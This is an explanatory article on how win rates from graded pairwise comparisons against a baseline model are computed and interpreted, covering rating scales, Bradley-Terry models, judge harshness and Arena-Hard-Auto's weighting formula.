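# Win rates from graded pairwise comparisons against a baseline: method, assumptions and pitfalls

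## What a win rate against a baseline measures

A win rate against a baseline measures how often a judge preferred a language model's replies to those of one fixed competitor, the baseline. Evaluators need such scores because many requests have no answer key. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test, but an essay or a piece of software can succeed in many ways, so a judge has to read two attempts and choose the better one. Since 2023 the judge has often been a second language model, which works faster than a person and costs far less.

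### From one prompt to a percentage

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng et al., 2024) reprints a real user's request for Python code that deletes every image that is not horizontal from a folder and its subfolders. Two models answer this request, which is called the prompt. The candidate is the model being evaluated. The baseline, which some papers call the anchor, is the fixed model, or occasionally a person's work, that evaluators compare every candidate with.

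The judge, a person or a language model, receives the prompt with both answers and chooses one of five labels, running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Suppose the candidate's code works and the baseline's code ignores the subfolders. One judge might call the candidate slightly better, while a stricter judge might call it much better. The label then becomes a grade of +2 if the candidate is much better, +1 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, −1 if it is slightly worse, and −2 if it is much worse.

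Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so many evaluators use a two-order protocol, in which the judge grades each pair twice with the positions swapped. If the judge gives +1 (candidate better) in one order and 0 (a tie) in the other, the prompt's average is +0.5. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, counts such a prompt as a win for the candidate despite the tie.

Evaluators combine the grades from several hundred prompts into a single number. The simplest is the collapsed win rate, which ignores the size of each win and counts a tie as half. A candidate with 230 wins, 70 ties and 200 losses on 500 prompts has a collapsed win rate of (230 + 35) / 500, or 53%. A linear score keeps the sizes by mapping the five grades to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and averaging them, so the prompt with +0.5 contributes 0.625. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a data set of judgements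 on 72 models, uses a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, which result from averaging five-grade scores over two orders. A weighted win rate instead counts a large win or loss several times.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of the win rate as 100 times the judge's average preference for the candidate across prompts, where 0 means the judge prefers the baseline's answer and 1 means it prefers the candidate's. The paper notes that the result is easy to read because it lies between 0% and 100%, swapping the candidate and baseline turns 70% into 30%, and a baseline compared with itself scores 50%.

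A 50% win rate therefore means parity with a particular opponent, on a particular set of prompts, according to a particular judge. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores exactly 50 on the first Arena-Hard leaderboard, where it is the baseline, and 22.1 on AlpacaEval, where the baseline is the later GPT-4 Turbo. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) used the same judge to score the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on two versions of Arena-Hard, which have different prompts and opponents. The model reached 81% on version 0.1 and 50% on version 2.0.

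### Why one baseline

The alternative to a baseline is a round robin, in which every model meets every other. A round robin of M models has M(M − 1)/2 pairings, a number that grows roughly with the square of M, whereas a baseline needs only M − 1. With 22 models, a round robin has 231 pairings and a baseline has 21. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ran the full round robin on 750 prompts, which took 173,250 comparisons for each judge. A baseline would take 15,750 on the same prompts.

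A baseline design also saves comparisons each time a model is added. A twenty-third model needs one new pairing in a baseline design and 22 in a round robin. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a full Arena-Hard-Auto evaluation costs $20 for 1,000 judgements, or two cents each. At that price, a developer can afford to run it many times during training to compare successive versions of a model.

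The drawback of using a baseline is that it compares candidates only indirectly. If two candidates both beat the baseline on the image-deleting prompt, the record of wins alone does not show which wrote the better code. *Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) classes such cases as unhelpful for ranking, along with those in which both candidates lose. A prompt is informative about the order of two candidates only when they receive different verdicts against the baseline.

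### Why grades

One reason to ask how much better an answer is than the baseline is that the judge can then distinguish more candidates. A judge restricted to "win" or "loss" can separate at most about half of all pairs of candidates on any one prompt, and only when half of the candidates beat the baseline. With five equally common grades, the share rises to four fifths, because a narrow winner and a clear winner now receive different verdicts.

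*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the post that launched Arena-Hard-Auto, gives a related reason for using five labels. They allow the benchmark to penalise a model more for a big loss than for a small one, and the post reports that this helped to separate models. The reasoning is sound, since a user would mind code that deletes the wrong files more than code with a clumsy variable name, though either could lose a comparison. But the grades do not determine whether a large loss should count as much as two small ones, or three, so that has to be decided separately.

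Papers often call the five labels a Likert scale, as Li and colleagues do, but this is a loose use of the term. The American psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced the method in 1932, measured an attitude by combining a respondent's graded answers to a set of items, usually eight or more. Strictly, the scale is that combination. A judge who compares two answers responds to a single item, which asks for a preference between them instead of agreement with a statement. There are also no other items to partly cancel out the oddities of its wording.

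### The Bradley-Terry model

Many leaderboards pass their comparisons through a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a strength and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

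Software finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so the analyst fixes one of them, for example by setting the baseline's to 0. The Elo rating in chess uses a similar formula, with base 10 instead of e and the difference divided by 400, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Suppose candidate X beats the baseline 75% of the time and candidate Y beats it 60% of the time. Their odds of winning are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, their strengths relative to the baseline are the natural logarithms of those odds, about 1.10 and 0.41. The model predicts that X would beat Y with probability 3 / (3 + 1.5), or two thirds. No judge has compared X with Y directly, so this prediction depends on the assumption that a single strength for each candidate is enough to predict the result.

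When every comparison involves the same baseline, each model's Bradley-Terry strength is a transformation of its collapsed win rate, and the two methods rank the models in the same order. The Bradley-Terry model is more useful when models were compared with different opponents, or when the analyst wants to add terms to the formula, such as one for answer length. The Arena-Hard-Auto leaderboard converts the strengths back into win rates against the baseline, which readers find easier to interpret.

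### From human votes to model judges

Humans can also compare replies side by side. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user sends one prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Dubois and colleagues treat automatic win rates as a cheap approximation to these votes, and most of the benchmarks described below check their rankings against Chatbot Arena's.

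LMSYS, a group of university researchers, published an early automatic version in March 2023 in *Vicuna* (2023), their announcement of an open chatbot. They put 80 questions to five chatbots and had GPT-4 compare the answers in pairs and mark each one out of ten, an exercise they called "fun and non-scientific". Vicuna's total came to 92% of ChatGPT's, but in the same judgements GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on only 45% of the questions. Vicuna's total also depended on its opponent, rising from 638 points beside ChatGPT to 704 beside the weaker Alpaca. This illustrates the main difficulty with marks given in a comparison, which is that the mark for one answer depends partly on the other.

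AlpacaEval, which began as a development tool for the Alpaca model, uses one baseline and 805 prompts. Its judge returns a probability of preferring the candidate, which also records the degree of preference. Arena-Hard-Auto followed in April 2024 with 500 harder prompts filtered from 200,000 user queries. It uses five labels and judges each pair of answers in both orders. WildBench, from the same year, also uses five outcomes but averages over three baselines of different strength, because Lin and colleagues considered a single baseline noisy and biased. It also offers a cheaper pointwise score, for which the judge rates each answer alone from 1 to 10.

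These benchmarks are still in use, with newer prompts and baselines. The table gives their standard settings, mostly as Lushtaku and colleagues list them. The baseline for the multilingual m-Arena-Hard comes from the same group's software.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Usual judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo |
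| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 500 | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | 250 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |
| m-Arena-Hard v2.0 | 498 in each of 23 languages | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
| WildBench | 1,024 | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 Turbo |

Every baseline in the table dates from 2025 or earlier. Researchers who develop training methods regularly use these win rates. For example, *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reports Arena-Hard-Auto win rates with ties counted as half. Other researchers study how win rates are measured. Lushtaku and colleagues built their software partly because companies change or withdraw closed judge models such as GPT-4o, after which nobody can reproduce the old scores. Their own runs use Gemma 4, a judge with downloadable weights.

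### What the number takes for granted

Averaging grades makes sense only if a grade means the same thing wherever it occurs. The average gives a "much better" on a poem the same weight as a "much better" on a proof, and comparing leaderboards from two judges treats their grades as equivalent even if one judge is more severe. Li and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus was far more reluctant than GPT-4 Turbo to declare one answer significantly better. Against the same baseline, the open model Yi-34B scored 23.1 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 46.6 with Claude 3 Opus. This gap shows that a win rate depends on the judge as well as the candidate, though severity cannot explain all of it, since the two judges also disagreed about which answers were better.

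A single judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 three times over the same 500 pairs, with the same instructions and the temperature set to zero. From one run to another, 21.2% of the prompts changed between win, tie and loss, but the overall score moved by about one point because changes in the two directions mostly cancelled out. An average over hundreds of prompts can therefore be fairly steady even when many of the judgements behind it are not, which makes the result on any one prompt less reliable than the average suggests.

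The procedure also assumes that the order of the answers doesn't matter, or at least that judging each pair in both orders removes its influence. Swapping the answers does balance the two positions, but it can also create ties. A judge who prefers whichever answer comes first will give +1 in one order and −1 in the other, and the average of 0 is the same score the pair would get if the judge thought the answers were equally good. Genuine ties are ambiguous too, because two excellent answers and two useless ones both score 0. Counting all of these ties as half a win is a convention, and its effect grows with the number of ties.

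The strongest assumption is that a baseline can be used to rank models that are never compared directly. This requires some degree of transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Don-Yehiya and colleagues assume that it holds "at least to some extent", knowing that earlier studies had found violations. Even if a judge's preferences are perfectly consistent on each prompt, the totals may not be transitive. Suppose the baseline's answers to three prompts each deserve 50 points, candidate A's deserve 60, 60 and 40, and candidate B's deserve 70, 45 and 45. A beats the baseline on two prompts and B beats it on only one, so the leaderboard places A first, even though B would beat A on two of the three prompts in a direct comparison.

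## The rating scale: how many grades, and how judges use them

Before judging starts, the evaluator has to decide how many grades to offer and whether to include a tie, because a judge can return only the verdicts the instructions allow.

### The labels

The shortest scale is a forced choice, in which the judge must say whether A or B is better. A third grade allows a tie. Arena-Hard-Auto and WildBench use five grades by also dividing wins into large and small ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the people comparing Meta's Llama 3 with other models chose from seven grades, with "better" between "slightly better" and "much better".

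In another design, the judge reads both answers and gives each a mark, instead of giving a single verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested a version with integer marks from 1 to 9 in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. The grade is the difference between the two marks, so it can take 17 values, from −8 to +8.

AlpacaEval's judge must pick one of two answers, but the software records a probability instead of the choice. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When the judge is about to name the better answer, AlpacaEval records the probability of the candidate's label. A probability of 0.7 enters the average as 0.7, so the recorded preference is continuous.

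| Design | What the judge can answer | Middle option |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A better, B better | None |
| Three grades | A better, tie, B better | Tie |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | A>>B, A>B, A~=B, B>A, B>>A | Approximately equal |
| WildBench | A++, A+, A=B, B+, B++ | "Of the same quality" |
| Llama 3 human evaluations | Much better, better or slightly better, for either side | About the same |
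| Paired marks | An integer from 1 to 9 for each answer | Equal marks |
| AlpacaEval | A better, B better, recorded as a probability | None, though 0.5 means no preference |

The wording of the middle option affects how often a judge should use it. The WildBench prompt (Lin et al.) reserves A=B for answers of the same quality and adds "Please use this choice sparingly". Arena-Hard-Auto's middle label only requires the answers to be about equal. If two scripts both delete the right images and one has slightly clearer comments, a judge following WildBench's instructions should call the clearer script slightly better, but could reasonably call the pair a tie on Arena-Hard-Auto. The two benchmarks can therefore have different tie rates because of their instructions alone.

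### The likeliest grade and the average grade

On any scale, a judge model assigns a probability to each grade, but most evaluators use only the grade it writes. When the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, the written grade is the most likely one. Evaluators can instead average all the grades, weighting each by its probability. The following invented probabilities show how far the two methods can diverge.

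| | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Likeliest grade | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | +1 | −0.45 |

On the first prompt, the judge outputs "tie", although it assigned a 45% probability to a win for the candidate and only 15% to a loss. On the second, it outputs "slightly better", although it assigned a 50% probability to a loss, most of it to a heavy loss. The average depends on the numbers the evaluator assigns to the grades.

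Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of the average grade with that of the most likely grade, using GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as judges. They used 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where people have verified which answer is better, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all the human judges had agreed. A correct verdict earned one point and a tie half a point. The judges graded answers separately from 1 to 9, graded them in pairs from 1 to 9, or made a forced choice, each with and without writing out their reasoning first. The average grade was more accurate in 92 of the 120 combinations of judge, format and test.

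The gains were largest when the judge marked each answer alone. Without written reasoning, using the average mark instead of the most likely one raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely marks were equal on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the average marks identified the better answer 72% of the time, whereas a tie counts as 50%. Multiplying 17% by the 22-point difference gives 3.7 of the 4 points gained. The same calculation for Llama, with ties on 35% of pairs and 69% accuracy on them, gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points.

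A strong judge that sees both answers together gains much less. GPT-4o's forced choices improved from 89.7% to 90.5%, and its paired marks from 87.4% to 87.6%. Llama's forced choices improved more, from 68.9% to 74.2% when it reasoned first, partly because averaging makes better use of judging each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge puts the chance that the candidate is better at 90% in one order and 40% in the other. The written verdicts conflict and cancel to a tie, but the probabilities average 65%, which favours the candidate. On a three-grade scale, combining the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

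When a judge writes out its reasoning before grading, it puts almost all its probability on one verdict, which removes most of the information that averaging could use. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of GPT-4o's forced-choice probabilities on RewardBench, with the options placed at 0 and 1. The average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Arena-Hard-Auto and WildBench both have the judge write an analysis before the grade, so averaging would probably change few of their verdicts when the judge is strong. Leaving out the analysis can make a weak judge less accurate. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B, a small model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench's forced choices, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

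### Two, three or five grades

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of labels in direct comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs where the average grade identified the better answer, with a tie again counted as half.

| Judge | RewardBench, 2 grades | 3 grades | 5 grades | MT-Bench, 2 grades | 3 grades | 5 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 88.6 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 84.7 |
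| GPT-4o, verdict only | 90.5 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | 74.2 | 73.2 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict only | 68.6 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

They conclude that two grades work best overall. The evidence is much stronger for the weaker judge, which lost 3 to 12 points with five grades instead of two. GPT-4o lost a point or less in three of its four comparisons and 2.6 points in the other.

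A tie option lowers scores more when the evaluator uses only the written verdicts. When Llama reasoned before answering, it scored 68.9% on RewardBench with a forced choice and 56.7% when it could also answer "tie". GPT-4o's score hardly changed, from 88.4% to 88.1%. A judge that always answered "tie" would score 50%, so Llama probably answered "tie" on many pairs it would have judged correctly if forced to choose.

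These accuracy figures measure only whether the judge named the winner, but five grades are meant to record the size of a win as well. Wang and colleagues also report the squared error between the judge's preference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average of the human votes. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o giving verdicts only had an error of 0.101 with two grades, 0.097 with three and 0.087 with five. On RewardBench, where every pair has one correct answer and no divided votes, five grades did worst, with an error of 0.106 against 0.077 for two. Five grades may therefore work better than a forced choice on prompts where reasonable people disagree, and worse on prompts with a clear winner.

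A scale can also be slightly worse at picking the winner of each pair and still rank models well over 500 prompts. Wang and colleagues note that they tested agreement on single pairs, whereas the Arena-Hard-Auto and WildBench papers tested whether models ranked in the same order as on Chatbot Arena.

### Scales with ten grades or more

A longer scale helps only if the judge uses the extra grades, and model judges often don't. When Wang and colleagues extended their scale for single answers from 9 to 99 marks, GPT-4o's most likely marks tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs instead of 17%. The judge tended toward round numbers. In one test on MT-Bench, it gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and each adjacent number 0.002. Using the average mark instead of the most likely one recovered the finer distinctions. Rounded to the nearest integer, average marks tied on only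 3% of pairs, compared with 16% on the shorter scale.

Other judges have shown a similar limit. ELITR-Bench, a 2024 test of questions about meetings, compared GPT-4's marks for answers, on a scale of 1 to 10, with human marks. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) reports that the marks fell into only three distinguishable groups, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10, and uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2 for this reason.

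In a larger test, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*) had 12 judge models mark answers one at a time on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. Each of the 5,000 prompts had two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. On the shorter scale, Llama 3.3 70B gave the preferred answer a higher mark on 50.1% of the prompts, an equal mark on 42.5% and a lower mark on 7.4%. On the longer scale, the figures were 61.2%, 27.1% and 11.7%. Ties fell by 15.4 points, while correct verdicts rose by 11.1 points and wrong ones by 4.3.

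Most of the other judges gained less from the longer scale. InternLM2.5 20B's tie rate fell by 35 points, but the verdicts that replaced those ties were split almost evenly between correct and wrong, as they would be if the judge had guessed. Averaged over all 12 judges, correct verdicts rose by 9.4 points and wrong ones by 8.2. The longer scale reduced ties without making most judges much better at telling which response was better, so a lower tie rate alone is not evidence of a better scale.

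The range of numbers can matter even when the number of available grades stays the same. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six model judges to rate 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two raters give identical scores and falls if they order the items differently or if one is consistently harsher. For example, if one rater gives five items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives each item one point less, their ordinary correlation is 1 but their intraclass correlation is 0.83.

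Agreement between the average person and the average model was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the number of available grades cannot explain why 0–10 did worst. The differences are also small, and 0–10 did best on the 25 items from MT-Bench. The experiment is better evidence that scores from different scales are not interchangeable than that any one scale is best. On MT-Bench, the intraclass correlation between a model's ratings of the same answers on the three scales averaged only 0.74, and it was 0.48 for Mistral 7B.

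The range made little difference to agreement within each group of raters. Over all the items, the reliability of both the human panel and the model panel stayed between 0.94 and 0.96 on all three scales. Psychologists have studied the number of grades for decades, mostly with questionnaires. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant on scales with between 2 and 101 options. Scales with two, three or four options were the least reliable and discriminated worst between respondents. Results improved up to about seven options, and people answered less consistently on a second occasion when they had more than ten. This research supports somewhat longer scales than the experiments with model judges do. But seven grades are easier to use when rating a restaurant than when comparing two answers,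 because most pairs of answers may be similar in quality.

### Harsh and lenient judges

Two judges can apply the same labels differently, as GPT-4 Turbo and the more lenient Claude 3 Opus did on Arena-Hard-Auto. Li and colleagues examined cases where the two disagreed and found the difference in harshness clearest in coding and mathematics, where a small mistake can spoil the final result. GPT-4 Turbo tended to give an answer with such a mistake a heavy loss, while Claude sometimes missed the mistake and, when it noticed one, often treated it as minor.

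The two judges' grades were identical or one step apart (which Li and colleagues call soft agreement) in 80% of cases. This is weaker agreement than it sounds, because two judges who picked at random among five equally common grades would be within one step of each other 52% of the time. If they picked the middle grades more often, with the five grades making up 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10% of verdicts, chance agreement would rise to about 64%.

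Soft agreement also doesn't guarantee that judges will rank the candidates the same way. In the example below, a strict judge and a lenient judge compare two candidates with the baseline on ten prompts and agree on every winner. They differ only on candidate X's four losses, which the strict judge grades as heavy and the lenient judge as slight.

| Candidate | Wins and losses | Strict judge's grades | Average | Lenient judge's grades | Average |
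|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 wins, 4 losses | six +1, four −2 | −0.2 | six +1, four −1 | +0.2 |
| Y | 5 wins, 5 losses | five +1, five −1 | 0 | five +1, five −1 | 0 |

The strict judge ranks Y first and the lenient judge ranks X first, although their grades are never more than one step apart and their soft agreement is 100%. The collapsed win rates are 60% for X and 50% for Y with either judge. Harshness would not change the order if it scaled every win and loss by the same factor. It changes the order here because the lenient judge gives the same grade to losses that the strict judge grades differently.

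In the Arena-Hard comparison, the two judges differed in more than harshness. Claude gave most of the weaker models higher scores than GPT-4 Turbo did, as a more lenient judge would, but it gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 a lower one, 30.6 instead of 37.9. That model led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 13 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and trailed it by 4 with Claude. GPT-4 Turbo's ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, which is some reason to think that its harsher grades carried useful information.

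More recent judges still differ in how they use a scale, at least when they mark answers one at a time. Girrbach and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B gave an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to the answers that GPT-4 had rejected, which left little room to mark the preferred answers higher. On the five-point scale, judges gave both answers the same mark on between 43% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 69% (InternLM2.5 20B) of prompts. The six models in Li, Zhao and colleagues' experiment agreed with one another about as well as people did when rating toxicity or the similarity of two sentences. But the model panel was less reliable than the human panel on MT-Bench's open-ended questions (0.63 compared with 0.90) and on summaries (0.57 compared with 0.93).

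The judges in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. A baseline should also reduce the differences between judges, because it gives them all the same standard of comparison, but the Arena-Hard results show that some differences remain.

### What a weak judge can recover

Without human verdicts to check against, an evaluator cannot measure a judge's accuracy. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, works out when the judge's scores are still enough to rank the candidates correctly. It assumes that each answer has a true grade, that the judge grades answers one at a time, and that there are unlimited prompts, so chance plays no part. The paper plots how often a judge gives each grade on a simplex, which is a line segment for two grades and a triangle for three.

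With two grades, "good" and "bad", even a poor judge can be enough. Let p be the share of a candidate's answers that are truly good, h the chance that the judge calls a good answer good, and f the chance that the judge calls a bad answer good. The share of the candidate's answers that the judge calls good is then

q = hp + f(1 − p) = f + (h − f)p.

If h is greater than f, and both are the same for every candidate, then q rises with p and the candidates appear in the right order. Suppose a very unreliable judge has an h of 0.7 and an f of 0.4. A candidate with 80% good answers scores 64%, and one with 60% good answers scores 58%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 6, but the order is correct, and the evaluator can find it without knowing h or f.

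This result requires the judge to be better than random (h must exceed f) and to have the same error rates for all candidates, a condition that Vossler and colleagues call strong constancy. They relax strong constancy to allow for judges that favour their own answers. If each judge's error rates are the same for every candidate except itself, two judges and four candidates are enough to recover the order.

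With three or more grades, the same conditions no longer guarantee the right order. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers from each of two candidates, X and Y, as poor, middling or excellent, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. If the judge is perfect, the marks are the true grades and X is slightly ahead. But the same marks could come from a harsh judge who recognises every poor answer but calls half of the middling answers poor and half of the excellent answers middling. In that case, the last two rows of the table give the true grades, and Y is ahead.

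| | Poor | Middling | Excellent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, as marked | 40 | 30 | 30 | 1.90 |
| Y, as marked | 35 | 45 | 20 | 1.85 |
| X, true grades if the judge is harsh | 40 | 0 | 60 | 2.20 |
| Y, true grades if the judge is harsh | 10 | 50 | 40 | 2.30 |

Both judges are consistent across candidates, and the better an answer is, the less likely either judge is to call it poor. The evaluator cannot tell from the marks which judge they have. More prompts would not help, and Vossler and colleagues prove that adding judges does not solve the problem in general either. Their theorem shows only that some candidates cannot be put in order, so many others may still be. If one candidate receives mostly 1s and another mostly 3s, almost any plausible assumption about the judge would give the same order.

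The theorem gives some support to collapsed win rates, because the algebra for two grades also works for wins and losses against a baseline. Here p is the share of prompts on which the candidate is truly better, and h and f are the judge's chances of declaring a win when the candidate is truly better or truly worse. However, constant error rates are harder to believe in a comparison, because a judge will make more mistakes about a candidate whose answers are close in quality to the baseline's than about one whose answers are far better or worse. The two-grade result also recovers only the candidates' order by share of wins. If heavy losses matter to the evaluator, that order is not enough, because a forced choice does not distinguish heavy losses from narrow ones.

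In five sets of real judgements, Vossler and colleagues also found that the number of grades did not determine whether a ranking was stable. They re-estimated each ranking while allowing the judges' error rates to vary more and more between candidates. On MT-Bench and SummEval, which both use several grades, the correlation between the new and original rankings stayed above 0.95. It fell to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, where judges marked answers right or wrong or abstained, and to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, which has three grades. The MT-Bench rankings were stable because the candidates were far apart. Many Omni-MATH candidates had received nearly the same mixture of grades, which made their rankings fragile.

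## Turning grades into a win rate

After the judging, each candidate has five counts. Let a be the number of large wins (+2), b the small wins (+1), t the ties (0), c the small losses (−1) and d the large losses (−2), and let n be their sum. The usual scores are all computed from these counts, but two of them can rank the same pair of candidates in opposite orders.

### The formulas

In this notation, the collapsed win rate and the linear score are

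collapsed win rate = (a + b + t/2) / n,

linear score = (a + 0.75b + 0.5t + 0.25c) / n.

WildBench reports a reward between −1 and +1, in which the grades are worth 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Each of these values is twice the linear value minus one, so the averages have the same relationship:

reward = (a + 0.5b − 0.5c − d) / n = 2 × linear score − 1.

Against the same baseline, the reward and the linear score always rank candidates in the same order.

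Arena-Hard-Auto counts a large win as three wins and a large loss as three losses, which increases the denominator as well as the numerator:

weighted win rate = (3a + b + t/2) / (3a + b + t + c + 3d).

Suppose the judge compares two candidates, X and Y, with the baseline on 100 prompts. X solves hard problems that the baseline gets wrong, but it writes clumsily and so loses narrowly on easy requests. Y writes well but sometimes fails badly.

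| | Large wins | Small wins | Ties | Small losses | Large losses | Collapsed | Linear | Reward | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 10 | 10 | 45 | 5 | 45% | 53.8% | +0.075 | 61.8% |
| Y | 5 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 60% | 52.5% | +0.05 | 50% |

Y leads by 15 points on the collapsed win rate. X leads by about one point on the linear score and by 12 on the weighted win rate, where it has 105 of 170 points and Y has 70 of 140.

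The order reverses because Y wins more often but X wins by larger margins. X has 25 more large wins than large losses and 35 fewer small wins than small losses. Y has 10 fewer large wins than large losses and 30 more small wins than small losses. If a large win is worth w small ones, X's net total is 25w − 35 and Y's is 30 − 10w. These are equal when w is 65/35, or about 1.86. The collapsed win rate sets w to 1, which favours Y, and the linear score sets it to 2, which slightly favours X.

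The collapsed win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the candidate's answer to the baseline's, which might matter to someone choosing between the two models for everyday use. The linear score is the candidate's average result on a scale from "much worse" to "much better". The weighted win rate is the candidate's share of all points awarded when large results carry three points and the others carry one.

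The weighted win rate is the wins' share of the total weight, so it can rank candidates differently from an average score that uses the same weights. Suppose candidate P has 65 small wins and 35 small losses, and candidate Q has 56 large wins and 44 large losses. If large wins, small wins, small losses and large losses score +3, +1, −1 and −3, Q has the higher average, 0.36 to 0.30. But P has the higher weighted win rate, 65% to Q's 56% (168/300). Q's rate would be the same if all its results were small, because tripling every weight doesn't change the share.

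The effect of a large loss also depends on how strong the candidate is. If a candidate has 80 of 100 points and one of its small wins becomes a large win, it has 82 of 102 points and its score rises by 0.4 percentage points. If one of its small losses becomes a large loss instead, it has 80 of 102 points and its score falls by 1.6. For a candidate with 20 of 100 points, the same changes raise the score by 1.6 or lower it by 0.4. Arena-Hard-Auto therefore penalises strong models heavily for occasional large losses and rewards weak models heavily for occasional large wins. With the linear score, either change moves any candidate's score by the same amount.

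With the two-order protocol, the evaluator must also choose whether to convert each verdict separately or average the two grades first. Suppose the judge grades a pair +2 in one order and −1 in the other. The linear score is 0.625 either way. The collapsed win rate is 50% if the two verdicts count separately, but 100% if the evaluator averages the grades first, as Yorke does, because their average, +0.5, is positive. The weighted win rate is 75% if the verdicts count separately.

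Two papers can therefore both report an "Arena-Hard-Auto win rate" but calculate it differently. The win rates in *SP^2DPO* apparently leave out the threefold weight. Without it, X would score 45%, compared with 61.8% under the official formula. The paper's method also records how often the judge used each of the five labels. This is good practice because anyone with those frequencies can calculate all the scores above.

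### Arena-Hard-Auto's script

The script show_result.py does the official calculation. Argilla's *Benchmarking with distilabel* reimplements it in public code with the same weights and statistical model, but uses only one order of the answers.

The script first turns each verdict into rows in a table of wins and losses. A small win or loss becomes one row, a large one becomes three identical rows, and a tie becomes one row marked as a tie. It skips any judgement without a readable label. X's 100 verdicts produce 170 rows: 90 for large wins, 10 for small wins, 10 for ties, 45 for small losses and 15 for large losses.

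Next, the script duplicates the whole table. It counts each tie as a win for one model in the first copy and for the other model in the second, so a tie is worth half a win. X now has 340 rows, with 210 wins and 130 losses.

The script then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the rows of all the candidates together, using logistic regression. It multiplies the strengths by 400 and shifts them so that the baseline has 1,000 points, as on a chess rating scale. X's odds of winning are 210 to 130, or 1.615 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 1.615 is 0.208, so X's rating is about 1,083. Finally, the leaderboard converts each rating back into a chance of beating the baseline:

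1 / (1 + 10^((1000 − 1083)/400)) = 61.8%.

This is the value the weighted formula gave directly.

Version 2.0 of the benchmark keeps the threefold weight. Yorke applied the benchmark's official method, including the style correction, to GPT-4.1's judgements of GPT-4.1 mini and got 48.0%, close to the published 48.6%.

The choice of three has little justification. Li and colleagues justify the heavier penalty by saying that it helps to separate models, but they do not derive its size. The judge's instructions, which Argilla reproduces, describe the grades as "significantly better" and "slightly better", and neither phrase implies a ratio of three to one. Argilla's code lets the user change the weights.

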